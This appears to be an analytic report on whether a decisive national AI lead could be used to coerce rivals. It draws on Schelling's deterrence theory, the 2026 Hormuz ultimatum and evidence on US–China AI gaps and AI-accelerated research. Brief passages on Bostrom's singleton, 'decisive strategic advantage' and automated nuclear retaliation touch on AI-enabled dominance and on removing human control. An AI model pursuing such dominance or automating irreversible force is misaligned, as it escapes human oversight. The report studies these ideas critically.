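# Coercing Rivals with a Decisive AI Lead: The Arguments For and Against

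## Deterrence, compellence and strategic stability

Coercion, in international relations, means using threats or limited harm to change what another state does. Deterrence is a threat meant to keep a state from doing something, while compellence is a threat meant to make it do something, stop something or give something up. Governments have used armies, blockades, trade embargoes and nuclear weapons for both, and some analysts now expect them to use artificial intelligence too. These analysts worry about a large capability lead, in which one state can use far more capable AI than its rivals can. The leading state might threaten to attack a rival's power grid, banks or missile-warning systems unless the rival meets its demands.

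### The Hormuz ultimatum

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 provides a recent, though imperfect, case. On 21 March President Donald Trump gave Iran 48 hours to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, through which nearly a fifth of the world's oil and natural gas passes. He threatened to "hit and obliterate" Iran's power plants, beginning with the biggest, if it refused, as Dlouhy (2026) reported for Bloomberg. Iran's military responded by threatening energy sites in the region linked to the United States, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump issues Hormuz ultimatum, threatens Iran power plants* (2026).

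Two weeks later the strait had still not fully reopened. Trump set a new deadline, and Iran refused again, saying that full traffic would resume only after it was compensated for war damage (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Issues Ultimatum to Hit Iran Power Plants After Rescue*, 2026). On 7 April, about ninety minutes before the deadline, the two governments agreed to a two-week truce. Fortune (2026) reported that Trump held off the strikes on power plants and bridges on condition that the strait reopen. Iran promised safe passage "via coordination" with its armed forces. A day later Iran announced that it had closed the strait again because Israel was still attacking Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon (Council on Foreign Relations, *As a Strait of Hormuz Standoff Grows*, 2026).

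A tentative deal later got tankers moving and ended an American blockade of Iran, according to KSL's *US lifts blockade of Iran*. But by 12 July Trump had declared the ceasefire over while talks on free passage continued, as The Straits Times' *US seeks free Strait of Hormuz access from Iran* (2026) reported, and on 26 August The Irish Times' *Iran and Oman discuss temporary Strait of Hormuz corridor* (2026) still described an impasse. The threat therefore moved Iran part of the way for a short time, but it accompanied nearly six weeks of bombing, and no one knows how much of that movement the ultimatum itself caused.

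The United States used AI in the air campaign behind the threat. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System, a program that pools intelligence data, to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. By a White House count, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. They struck over 1,000 in the first 24 hours, which CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* puts at ten times what was possible before Maven. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes an earlier demonstration in which 20 people using the system did work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. Defense One (2026) reported that Anthropic's chatbot Claude is part of Maven.

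Still, this case is weak evidence about AI, because power plants are large and do not move, and the United States could probably have destroyed Iran's without this software. Maven plausibly added speed, and with it the prospect of Iran losing a great deal in a few days. The case is more useful for showing the parts of a compellent threat: a demand, a deadline, a harm, and a target that has to judge whether giving in will end the harm.

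### Coercion and brute force

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the first chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), the American economist Thomas Schelling distinguished taking something by brute force from coercing its owner into handing it over. An army that wants to seize a hill has to overcome the defenders' strength, whatever they want, but a coercer has to work on the target's wishes and fears and gets nothing unless the target decides to cooperate. Schelling illustrates the difference with a hold from unarmed combat. A policeman who knocks a man out has to carry him to jail, but a policeman who uses a painful grip that eases as long as the man keeps walking can make him walk there.

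Cutting a country's electricity can be part of taking something by force, and threatening to cut it can be a way to coerce. On 3 January 2026 American forces raided Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. Trump said afterwards that the lights in Caracas had gone off thanks to "a certain expertise we have", but *Layered Ambiguity*, a paper from the London defence institute RUSI, stresses how little outsiders know about what cyber operations contributed. Whatever caused the blackout, the United States was not offering the Venezuelan government a choice that night. The raid took by force what months of pressure, including the seizure of oil tankers, had failed to achieve. The threat to Iran's power plants, by contrast, was meant to influence a decision that Iran had yet to make.

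Brute force and coercion differ in two further ways that matter in a contest between unequal states. First, a good enough defence stops an attack, but the ability to hurt an opponent does not stop that opponent from hurting back. A state that cannot win a war may therefore still be able to hurt the one that would, and being far behind in AI does not by itself remove a target's power to do so. Second, brute force has to be used to succeed, while a threat succeeds best when it is not carried out. If the United States had destroyed the power plants on the evening of 7 April, it could no longer have bargained with the threat to destroy them.

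Every coercive threat needs an assurance, a stated or implied promise that a target that complies will escape both the harm and further demands. A target that expects to suffer whatever it does has no reason to concede. Schelling adds that the two sides' interests cannot be wholly opposed. There has to be some outcome that the coercer prefers to inflicting the harm and the target prefers to suffering it.

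### Why compellence is usually harder

Soldiers and officials tend to be more comfortable with deterrence than with compellence. *Arms and Influence* coined the word "compellence" because English had no ready counterpart to "deterrence", and *Coercion Theory* (2020), an introduction for practitioners, notes that officers who understand deterrence well may still recoil from the idea that their job involves threatening people. Some scholars use "coercion" to mean only compellence, but Schelling's wider usage, which covers both, is more convenient.

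In "The Art of Commitment," the book's second chapter, Schelling distinguishes deterrence from compellence by who has to move. A driver who parks across a road has done all he needs to do, and the other driver decides whether they collide. If the second driver instead threatens to ram the parked car unless it moves, he has to make the threat credible by going so fast that he can no longer stop and only the man in the parked car can prevent the crash.

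A deterrent threat can be far out of proportion to what it protects, because if it works, it never has to be carried out. Compellence often requires the coercer to inflict harm until the target gives way, so the coercer must choose an action that it can itself tolerate for that long.

Compellence also needs a deadline. A deterrent threat such as "do not cross this line" can stand indefinitely, and the other side chooses when to test it. A demand to leave has little force without a date, which must give the target enough time to comply but not so much that it can ignore the demand. Trump's deadlines show how hard this is to manage. He gave 48 hours in March, then set a new date in April, and a truce came an hour and a half before that deadline. Moving a deadline can lead the target to expect that the next one will move too.

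A compellent demand is harder to define than a deterrent one, because telling a rival to "go back" leaves open how far, whereas "stay where you are" is clear. Trump wanted the "COMPLETE, IMMEDIATE, and SAFE OPENING" of the Strait of Hormuz. Iran offered passage supervised by its armed forces and subject to "technical limitations", which both sides could call reopening.

Giving in to an ultimatum is also more visible than being deterred. A deterred state can say it never meant to attack, and no one can prove otherwise, but a state that obeys an ultimatum does so publicly, after refusing, with its own citizens watching. Schelling thought compellent pressure could defeat itself this way, because threatening a state makes it harder for that state to comply. He therefore saw some merit in private or deliberately vague demands. Iran's insistence on "coordination" may have served a similar purpose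 by letting its government present the opening of the strait as something it still controlled. Both governments went on to claim victory.

The hardest part of compellence may be making the assurance credible. In deterrence, each day that the target stays back and is not attacked shows both sides that the bargain holds. In compellence, the target has to retreat before it can check whether the coercer will keep its promise not to demand more. In the Iranian case, a third country made this problem worse. Pakistan's prime minister said that the truce covered Lebanon, Israel's said that it did not, and within hours Israeli aircraft were striking Beirut.

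Schelling reasoned from examples and did not treat the distinction between deterrence and compellence as absolute. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States had to compel the Soviet Union to remove its missiles from the island, but it found a move with some of deterrence's advantages. Blockades attract coercers because they leave the next decision to the other side. The United States put a naval blockade in place and waited, so Soviet ships had to choose between turning back and risking a collision.

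### A hard case: "stop your AI programme"

When a state threatens to punish a rival unless it stops developing advanced AI, advocates often describe the threat as deterrence. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, for instance, have proposed a regime of "mutually assured AI malfunction", a term modelled on mutual assured destruction, to keep great powers from destabilising one another with superintelligent AI. Such threats are phrased like deterrence, as demands not to build something.

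If the rival is already building it, however, the demand is much like compellence. Schelling considered threats against something the opponent is already doing, and noted that the coercer again needs a deadline and may again have to act first. The remaining difficulties are worse for some activities than for others. A demand for no spy flights at all is clear because the flights are easy to define, but even a demand to end all support for an insurgency is ambiguous because such support is diffuse and hard to observe.

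*Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) argues that it is harder to deter a state from developing a capability than from using it. The threatening state would need to say which capability is forbidden, but it cannot describe in advance an AI system that does not yet exist. It would need reliable signs that a rival was close to a tipping point. If everyone believes that AI brings an enormous strategic advantage, there may be no penalty large enough to make a government forgo it. Private companies do most of the development, mainly for civilian customers, so it is also unclear whom to threaten.

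Lonergan does see some leverage in threats against physical targets, namely data centres, their power supply and advanced chips. Such threats might affect a rival's calculations even where a general ban on "superintelligence" would not. Prohibiting a specific military use in a specific crisis is easier still, though the opacity of AI systems makes it possible to dispute whether anyone has broken the rule.

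Whether a demand is deterrence or compellence depends on what the target is already doing. Telling a state not to connect AI to its nuclear launch system is deterrence if it has not done so. Telling it to shut down its existing laboratories is compellence, and a demanding form of it, because the state would lose part of its ability to resist the next demand. A cap on the size of future training runs falls in between. It is deterrent in form, but works like deterrence only if both governments can see where the limit is.

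### Second strikes and strategic stability

Nuclear weapons set the outer limit on what states can demand of one another. Second-strike capability is the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating nuclear attack, and it depends on weapons that survive, such as missiles on submarines or mobile launchers. To escape retaliation, an attacker would need a disarming (or "splendid") first strike, which destroys or disables all of a rival's nuclear forces before the rival can use them. Such a strike fails if even a few weapons survive. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) attributes the restraint between nuclear powers since the late 1950s to the near-impossibility of such a strike.

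Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear power gains by striking first in a crisis or by racing to build more arms. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the introduction to a scholarly roundtable, uses a narrower definition, in which rivals deter each other and have no rational incentive to escalate a conflict to nuclear use. The wider definition has the advantage of separating the incentive to strike first from the incentive to build more arms, since either can arise without the other.

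Crisis stability concerns the days and minutes of a confrontation. It fails when a government thinks it will lose its weapons unless it uses them at once. Arms-race stability concerns the years between confrontations, and fails when each side sees a gain in building more weapons or a danger in not doing so. Two states whose submarines are perfectly safe from attack might have nothing to gain from shooting first and still bankrupt themselves building missiles.

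Pimpale expects a large AI lead to strain both arms-race stability and crisis stability. If governments come to doubt that their deterrents would survive, they have reason to enlarge their arsenals, which weakens arms-race stability. They also have reason to shorten the time for decisions and rely on launch on warning, the practice of firing nuclear missiles when sensors report an attack, before it lands. This weakens crisis stability because it makes a false alarm more dangerous. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* lists other possible sources of instability, including miscalculation by machines, accidents and the speed of AI-enabled warfare, which could arise without any attempt at coercion.

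Assurance matters here too because, as Schelling saw, a government that believes it will be attacked whatever it does has more reason to strike, and to do so sooner. A threat that would normally deter a government can therefore provoke it to attack if it is frightened.

### A test for when a target complies

Schelling described coercion as finding a bargain in which the target is better off complying once it takes the threatened penalty into account. The arithmetic below is this report's own simplification of his idea.

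Let H be the harm that the coercer threatens, and p the chance, in the target's eyes, that the coercer carries out the threat after a refusal. On average, then, refusing costs the target pH. Let V be the value to the target of what it must give up, with any humiliation counted in. Let q be the chance that the harm comes anyway after the target has complied, whether because the coercer breaks its word or because it cannot stop what it has started. Complying costs V + qH. The target complies when V + qH is less than pH, which rearranges to:

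**V < (p − q)H**

Here p measures the credibility of the threat, and a low q means a good assurance. The base case, in arbitrary units, is V = 30, with p = 0.6 and q = 0.1. If H is 50, the right-hand side is 25, which is less than V, so the target refuses. If H is 100, the right-hand side rises to 50 and the target complies. The threshold between refusing and complying is H = 60.

| V | p | q | H | Cost of refusing (pH) | Cost of complying (V + qH) | Result |
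|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 50 | 30 | 35 | Refuses |
| 30 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 100 | 60 | 40 | Complies |
| 30 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 100 | 60 | 70 | Refuses |
| 30 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1,000 | 600 | 630 | Refuses |

The most important case is the last row, where p is no greater than q. The right-hand side is then zero or less, so no threat, however severe, can compel the target. The target expects that complying would not reduce its risk, so it may as well keep what it has.

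Arguments for AI-enabled compellence mostly concern p and H. Pimpale, for example, writes that a state which had used its AI lead to escape nuclear retaliation could credibly threaten to win almost any war. But that lead would not necessarily lower q. Lonergan points out that speed and autonomy can make a threatened punishment more believable but also undermine reassurance, if the punishment arrives too fast for anyone to halt it. With H at 70, the target in the base case complies because the right-hand side, 35, exceeds 30. If faster weapons raised p to 0.8 and q to 0.4, the right-hand side would drop to 28, and the target would refuse even though the threat had become more credible.

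The same arithmetic shows why deterrence tends to be easier. The target gives up something it does not yet have, so V is often smaller, and q falls with every quiet year. The arithmetic also loosely fits what Iran did in April. Two weeks of supervised passage was a small concession, so V was low, and it was easy to take back. The first item on Iran's list of terms was a complete halt to attacks on it and its allies, in effect a request for a lower q. When the strikes on Lebanon continued, Iran withdrew its side of the deal. Nobody outside Tehran knows what numbers its leaders had in mind, or whether they thought in such terms.

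Governments do not weigh costs and benefits as a single actor. Schelling observed that Hitler could not be coerced but some of his generals could, and that leaders who would lose everything by yielding may hold out long after their country would be better off giving in. In such cases, V should be measured for the people in office rather than for the country as a whole.

A threat is believable only if the coercer would not lose more than it gained by carrying it out. Schelling gives an example from the film of *A High Wind in Jamaica*, in which a pirate captain holds a knife to a captive's throat to learn where some money is hidden. The captive says nothing, and the mate laughs because the captive knows that he can't tell them if they cut his throat. In the Gulf, carrying out the threat risked further Iranian attacks on the energy supplies of America's partners, a danger Iran had demonstrated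 by striking Kuwait's oil headquarters. Against a state with a second-strike capability, the coercer could lose its own cities, which is why a nuclear threat on behalf of a modest demand is so hard to believe.

Schelling spent much of his chapter on ways round this. A threat that would hurt the coercer can still be credible if the target thinks the coercer cannot back out, as when an army burns the bridge behind it. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, told the American diplomat Averell Harriman in 1959 that if tanks moved on Berlin "our rockets will fly automatically." Machines could make such a claim true. An article in War on the Rocks notes that the Soviet "Dead Hand" system existed to guarantee retaliation even if an attack killed the leadership, and suggests that a state could use automated nuclear systems offensively, for instance by invading a neighbour and threatening nuclear use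 if NATO intervened. Schelling doubted that a government with a reputation for responsibility could rely on looking reckless. Automatic threats are also less suited to compellence because a coercer that cannot call off the punishment cannot promise to spare a target that complies, so automation may raise q as much as it raises p.

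## The argument that an AI lead lets a state compel its rivals

Writers who expect AI to make compellence easier think that a large enough lead would raise both the harm a coercer can threaten (H) and the credibility of the threat (p). Few of them set the argument out step by step, but it needs five premises:

1. One state gains a large capability lead over its rivals.
2. The lead extends across cyber operations, intelligence, weapons research and planning, which makes it a coupled advantage.
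3. The lead lets the state do a rival grave harm while limiting what the rival can do in reply.
4. The rival believes this.
5. The rival would rather comply than resist.

If premises 1 to 3 were the only true ones, the leader could win a war but might still fail to coerce anyone. Most writing on AI dominance is about the leader's power and covers the target only briefly.

### Who makes the argument

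The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He asked whether the first project to build an AI far beyond human ability would gain enough superiority to dominate the world. He also described a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making body at the top that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) cites the singleton as the end point of such dominance. Both ideas describe how much power a leader has but leave open whether it gets its way by threats, by force or by neither.

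The fullest version of the argument comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to be militarily decisive, and thinks a lead of months might be if progress were fast enough. He thinks the advantage would hold even against a rival's nuclear deterrent. In his account, once an American victory was clear, the United States would offer China and other adversaries a deal, and they would have to negotiate because "they'll know they won't win." His version covers all five premises, but he gives the last two only a few sentences.

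Aschenbrenner's main historical comparison is the Gulf War of 1991, in which a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed much of Iraq's army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition counted 292 dead, against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis. The comparison depends on military technology advancing about ten times as fast as it used to, so that a lead of two or three years in AI becomes one of 20 or 30 years in weapons. Aschenbrenner expects AI to compress a century of such advances into less than a decade. The war is also an example of brute force rather than coercion, since Iraq had refused to leave Kuwait before the fighting began.

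*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes two levels of advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state project power widely and subdue adversaries without upsetting nuclear deterrence, using, for example, next-generation drones or a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would overturn the nuclear balance as well, and its holder could "reshape world affairs on its own terms". Under subnuclear dominance, the target could still destroy the coercer's cities, so the coercer would have to keep its demands well short of anything the target might use nuclear weapons to resist. Hendrycks and colleagues also expect rivals to sabotage the leader's AI projects before they receive any demand.

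Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, an American research organisation, wrote about "wonder weapons" in a February 2025 paper. A month later, Mitre (2025) presented the idea to a Senate subcommittee in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*. He warned that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most important tasks, might give the first state to have it an advantage through the "sudden emergence of a decisive wonder weapon", with a cyber capability as his example. One such weapon would be enough, so this version of the argument does not need a coupled advantage. According to NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Mitre said in a talk that June that no such weapon yet existed.

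Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, makes a milder claim. In essays that Amadori and colleagues quote, he hopes that democracies can turn a temporary lead in AI into a "durable advantage", and imagines an "eternal 1991" in which they keep the upper hand. He mainly wants them to be strong enough that autocracies cannot conquer or sabotage them, and the quoted passages contain no threat. In visions of this kind, as Amadori and colleagues describe them, the leading democracies use diplomacy to press other states to limit AI, and perhaps to reform their governments. But when one side could disable the other's defences, there is an implicit threat in the negotiation.

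Some scholars reject the claim that an AI lead would protect a state from retaliation. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI will not end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers. Karl Mueller, another contributor, stresses that leaders act on what they believe about a technology, regardless of what it can actually do. A target might therefore give in to a state whose lead could do it little harm, or defy a state whose lead could hurt it badly.

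### What the leader might demand

The authors say far more about the power a lead would bring than about what its holder would demand. The omission is serious because the more the target values what is demanded (V), the more severe the threat must be. If the target in the base case valued it at 300 instead of 30, the threatened harm would have to exceed 600 instead of 60.

Inspection is probably the easiest demand for a rival to concede, but it is still a hard one. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, point out that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to examine both military and economic secrets. Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) discusses verification in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, but as part of a slowdown that both the United States and China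 accept. Inspection is easier for a government to accept when it can send inspectors of its own.

These writers most often discuss demanding that the target halt or limit its AI programme. Amadori and colleagues write that a leader could stop all other AI programmes "either through threat or actual military engagement". *Please Don't Win the AI Race*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents a fictional scenario as a warning. The American Congress, fearing Chinese AI, agrees to threaten China with a pre-emptive nuclear strike if it does not quickly comply with a moratorium on AI development. Aschenbrenner's deal is one of the few versions to include an assurance. Rivals would accept nonproliferation and safety norms, and in return the United States would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and guarantee not to interfere in their affairs.

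None of these authors proposes using an AI lead to demand territory. Aschenbrenner and Delaney mention Taiwan, but as a place where a war might start. These authors discuss regime change mostly as something China would fear. Delaney notes that the United States has sometimes pursued it against governments it saw as challenging its core interests, and that China would take large risks to protect its sovereignty.

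| Demand, roughly from cheapest to dearest | What the target loses | Who discusses it |
|---|---|---|
| Accept inspection | Military and commercial secrets | Delaney, as part of a mutual slowdown |
| Halt or limit its AI programme | Future power, and some ability to resist the next demand | Aschenbrenner; Amadori and colleagues; *Please Don't Win the AI Race* |
| Cede territory | Land, people and standing at home | None of these authors |
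| Change its government | The leaders' own hold on power | Delaney, as a Chinese fear; Amadori and colleagues, as pressure for democratic reform |

The order is debatable. If AI comes to determine national power, a government might rather lose an island than its laboratories. A halt, which the paper presents as the most natural demand, is harder to obtain than it looks, partly because it leaves the target weaker and so raises q, the risk of harm after complying. If q rose from 0.1 to 0.3, the threatened harm would have to exceed 100 instead of 60 to secure a demand worth 30.

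### How a small lead could grow

American and Chinese developers are only months apart, so the argument requires a mechanism that turns a small lead into a large one. Its supporters usually say that AI will do AI research. A firm's best model helps to write training code, design experiments and find faults, so the next model arrives sooner and is better at research. Amadori and colleagues identify this loop as the first step in what they call the "dominance doctrine". They explain that the doctrine's supporters expect any gap to widen faster and faster once AI does most of the research.

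Faster AI progress could make the gap in capability much larger even if the follower stays the same number of months behind. Suppose a follower trails by seven months and both sides advance by one unit a month, so the gap is seven units. If both then progress 1.9 times as fast and the follower still trails by seven months, the gap is 13.3 units. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, makes this point about rival firms in a fast research loop.

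The second effect is stronger and arises if the leader speeds up but the follower does not. In a year the leader would advance 22.8 units and the follower 12, so a gap of seven units would grow to 17.8. At its old pace the follower would need almost a year and a half to cover that distance, and the leader would keep advancing in the meantime. This is an extreme case, because followers also use AI in their research.

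In *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why have American models pulled ahead again?"), Qi Ruifeng (祁瑞峰, 2026) cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that the measured capabilities of Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. METR thought the main cause was probably Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but could not rule out other causes.

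Other evidence supports the same conclusion but is similarly uncertain. METR (2026) cites self-reports that AI made researchers about four times as productive at Anthropic and about twice as productive in METR's own study, and notes that both sources urge great caution. Anthropic has also reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa, in METR's *Notes*, infers from that figure that coding agents have more than doubled what individual researchers get done. But doubling each researcher's output may not double the pace of progress, because experiments also need chips and time. The feedback loop sustains itself only if each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to outweigh the added difficulty of the next improvement.

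Recent data suggest that progress has sped up in pretraining, the first stage in building a language model, in which it learns to predict a very large body of text. Developers measure this progress by loss, or log-perplexity, which is lower when a model better predicts text it has not seen. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published this measure for OpenAI's models on 22 November. Two days later METR's Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the results for 13 models, tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year since February, roughly seven times as fast.

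This does not show that AI progress became seven times faster. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. They had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, largely because of reinforcement learning, a later stage in which models learn by trial and feedback. Kaplan (2026), who published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply to OpenAI's, also notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss leaves out this later stage. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader capability indices show no break in trend like the one in OpenAI's loss data. METR's tentative explanation for this difference is that models vary in how much they gain from producing longer outputs.

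The acceleration may also be a one-off. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, OpenAI was catching up with its own plans, and the rate should fall back. The data are not enough to tell whether this explanation is right. Because they come from one American firm, they are also not enough to tell whether the gap with China has changed.

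The leading firms have probably sped up, and AI has probably contributed, but nobody has yet shown the runaway loop that the dominance doctrine depends on. Qi observes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic says its research runs without people, and human researchers still choose the research directions and allocate the computing power.

### How large the lead is now

Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one capability index, finds that American developers have built every leading model since 2023. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In spring 2026, the American government's testing centre, CAISI, estimated that DeepSeek V4, the most capable Chinese model it had assessed by then, was about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight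 months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

In July the Chinese firm Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in one set of tests of front-end coding, the part of software that users see. Axios covered the release under the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, judged that the model was still at least four months behind overall, and more likely six. He thought the gap had shrunk in months but that "the months are denser now", which is another way of making Cotra's point about calendar time.

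Reports from the autumn differ widely on the size of the AI gap between the US and China. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at around 3 per cent, the smallest on record. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) described a gap of up to nine months. According to Qi, the December ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon 62 each. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 and came twelfth.

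Part of that last gap comes from the choice of tests. Artificial Analysis revised its index in late October, adding harder reasoning, realistic software engineering, scientific tasks and more questions that developers cannot see in advance. On the earlier version, the same Kimi model ranked fourth in the world. Qi thinks the new tests come closer to measuring what matters, which is long, difficult work done without supervision. That seems right for coercion too, since planning a campaign or designing a weapon is little like answering a short exam question. Easy tests also make models look more alike, because the best ones all score near the top. Even so, a measured gap that can be 3 per cent in October and 18 points in December is a poor basis for an ultimatum.

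The leading American firms are much closer to one another, three points apart on the same index. Cotra found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had stayed within a few months of each other for about two years. An early Anthropic investor presentation, quoted by Amadori and colleagues, predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. So far Anthropic's closest competitors have kept pace. China has more firms near the front. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American firms with a changing group of dozens in China, so the failure of one Chinese laboratory would not leave the country without a strong model.

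Public rankings leave out unreleased models. Cotra and Denain plot one internal OpenAI model on their chart but exclude it from their trend line. A firm can use such a model in its research before any rival can test or copy it, so the true American lead could be larger than the published one. Chinese firms may also hold models back, but there is no comparable evidence about them.

Computing power is the clearest American advantage. According to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, the United States had about 75 per cent of the total performance of the world's AI chip clusters in May 2025, and China had 15 per cent. With five times the computing power, a state can run more experiments and more copies of a finished model, even when its rival's model is equally good.

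A state may not be able to use an AI lead that its companies hold. Segal describes how Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk while the firm's Claude model was supporting American operations in Iran. A government in that position has the world's best AI within its borders but may have to overcome the owner's objections to use it. China's policy of military-civil fusion, which speeds civilian technology to the armed forces, is meant to avoid that problem.

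### What narrows a lead

Followers do not have to repeat everything the leader did. They can read its papers, hire people who know its methods and start from models that anyone can download. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best downloadable, or "open-weight", models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, about the difference in capability between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Britain's AI Security Institute had put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Open-weight models limit how far behind any state need fall, even one with no AI industry, as long as it has chips to run them and someone keeps publishing them.

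Rivals can also catch up through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The most useful outputs show how the stronger model works through a task, such as reading a large program, finding the fault, testing a repair and trying again after failing. In February 2026, Anthropic said it had traced more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 accounts, to groups linked to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Qi cautions that this is Anthropic's own attribution, and that nobody knows how much the exchanges improved the Chinese models.

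American firms are trying harder to block distillation, and Washington has tightened export controls on chips. Qi considers how these changes combine with automated research. In the past, improvements in American models also helped Chinese developers, who could distill the better models to improve their own. If American firms keep their best systems internal, the improvements speed up their own research without helping anyone else's. Qi does not think there is enough evidence yet that a lasting gap has opened.

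Theft could close the gap much faster. In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought China could easily steal the secrets of American laboratories. He believed that the essential algorithms could be explained in an hour-long call, and that a stolen copy of an automated researcher would let China start its own research loop. Delaney accepts that if a follower could still steal models when the leader was well into such a loop, a large lead might never form, but notes that China's shortage of computing power could hold it back even with the same models.

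Even if a state keeps its lead despite all this, its armed forces still have to adopt AI. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, interviewed senior national security figures, who often named adoption as the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the US Navy, compared a military that cannot absorb AI to a diner facing a feast with his jaw "wired shut". RAND (2026) likewise divides national competition in AI into five races. The race to build AGI is separate from the races to gain military power from AI and to adopt it across the economy, so a state could win the first and do badly in the others.

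Pruet and colleagues suggest measuring part of this delay as the time from a government's decision to use a country's computing power for a national purpose until that power is available. In a crisis lasting days, a country with fewer chips but a shorter delay might have more AI at its disposal. Slow adoption is less of an obstacle for tools that need little new equipment than for ships, sensors and drone factories, which take longer to build. The Maven system has already changed how fast American forces choose targets, and Aschenbrenner thinks superhuman hacking might be decisive before the leader has deployed its AI widely.

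### Whether one lead brings many

The idea of a coupled advantage rests on Pruet and colleagues' observation that recent models have tended to make large gains in mathematics, coding, writing and other tasks at the same time. If that continues, they reason, the group that first passes one important threshold will be the first to pass many. A rival would then face the leader's advantages in hacking, intelligence analysis and planning together, with no time to adapt to them one by one.

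Coupling matters for coercion because harms can add up. In the base case, the target refuses when H is 50 but complies when the leader's advantage raises it to 100. The leader might reach 100 with one threat twice as severe, or with two separate threats of 50, neither of which would be enough alone. Better intelligence could also help the leader judge what the target values most, and better planning could help it time its demands.

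The evidence for coupling comes mostly from text-based tasks whose results someone can check. Pruet and colleagues acknowledge that progress has favoured problems with clear right and wrong answers. Weapons research also needs laboratories, materials and tests, and intelligence work needs secret sources. They still take seriously the possibility that AI will speed up military science, and imagine it making research on undersea sensing ten times faster, which would fit a century of progress into a decade. Aschenbrenner's Gulf War comparison requires the same rate. Their paper also quotes the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who warn that AI might slow science down if good predictions let researchers keep using flawed theories. The paper finds that the case for acceleration is growing stronger but rests on very few measurements.

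There are also signs that AI is what Pruet and colleagues call "spiky", meaning extraordinary in some areas and ordinary in others. Kimi K3 won tests of front-end coding in the same month that British and American government testers found it significantly below the newest leading models in cyber capability (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The American lead was thus much larger in cyber capability, which is useful for coercion, than in building websites. China also has strengths of its own. Qi ranks ByteDance's Seedance among the world's best video generators and thinks that Chinese manufacturing could supply better data for robotics. A state that leads in cyber operations but trails in drones and robots has a real advantage, but a narrower one than the argument describes.

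A spiky lead could still be dangerous, because some abilities matter only past a threshold. Pruet and colleagues give the example of planning, where some moves look attractive at first but turn out badly several steps later. If one side's AI can reliably look eight steps ahead and the other's only six, the first side can set traps at the seventh step that the second cannot see. A modest difference in skill then produces a sudden difference in results. Such a lead might let a state make one frightening threat, but the target would know which part of its defences to repair, and the leading state might have no second threat ready.

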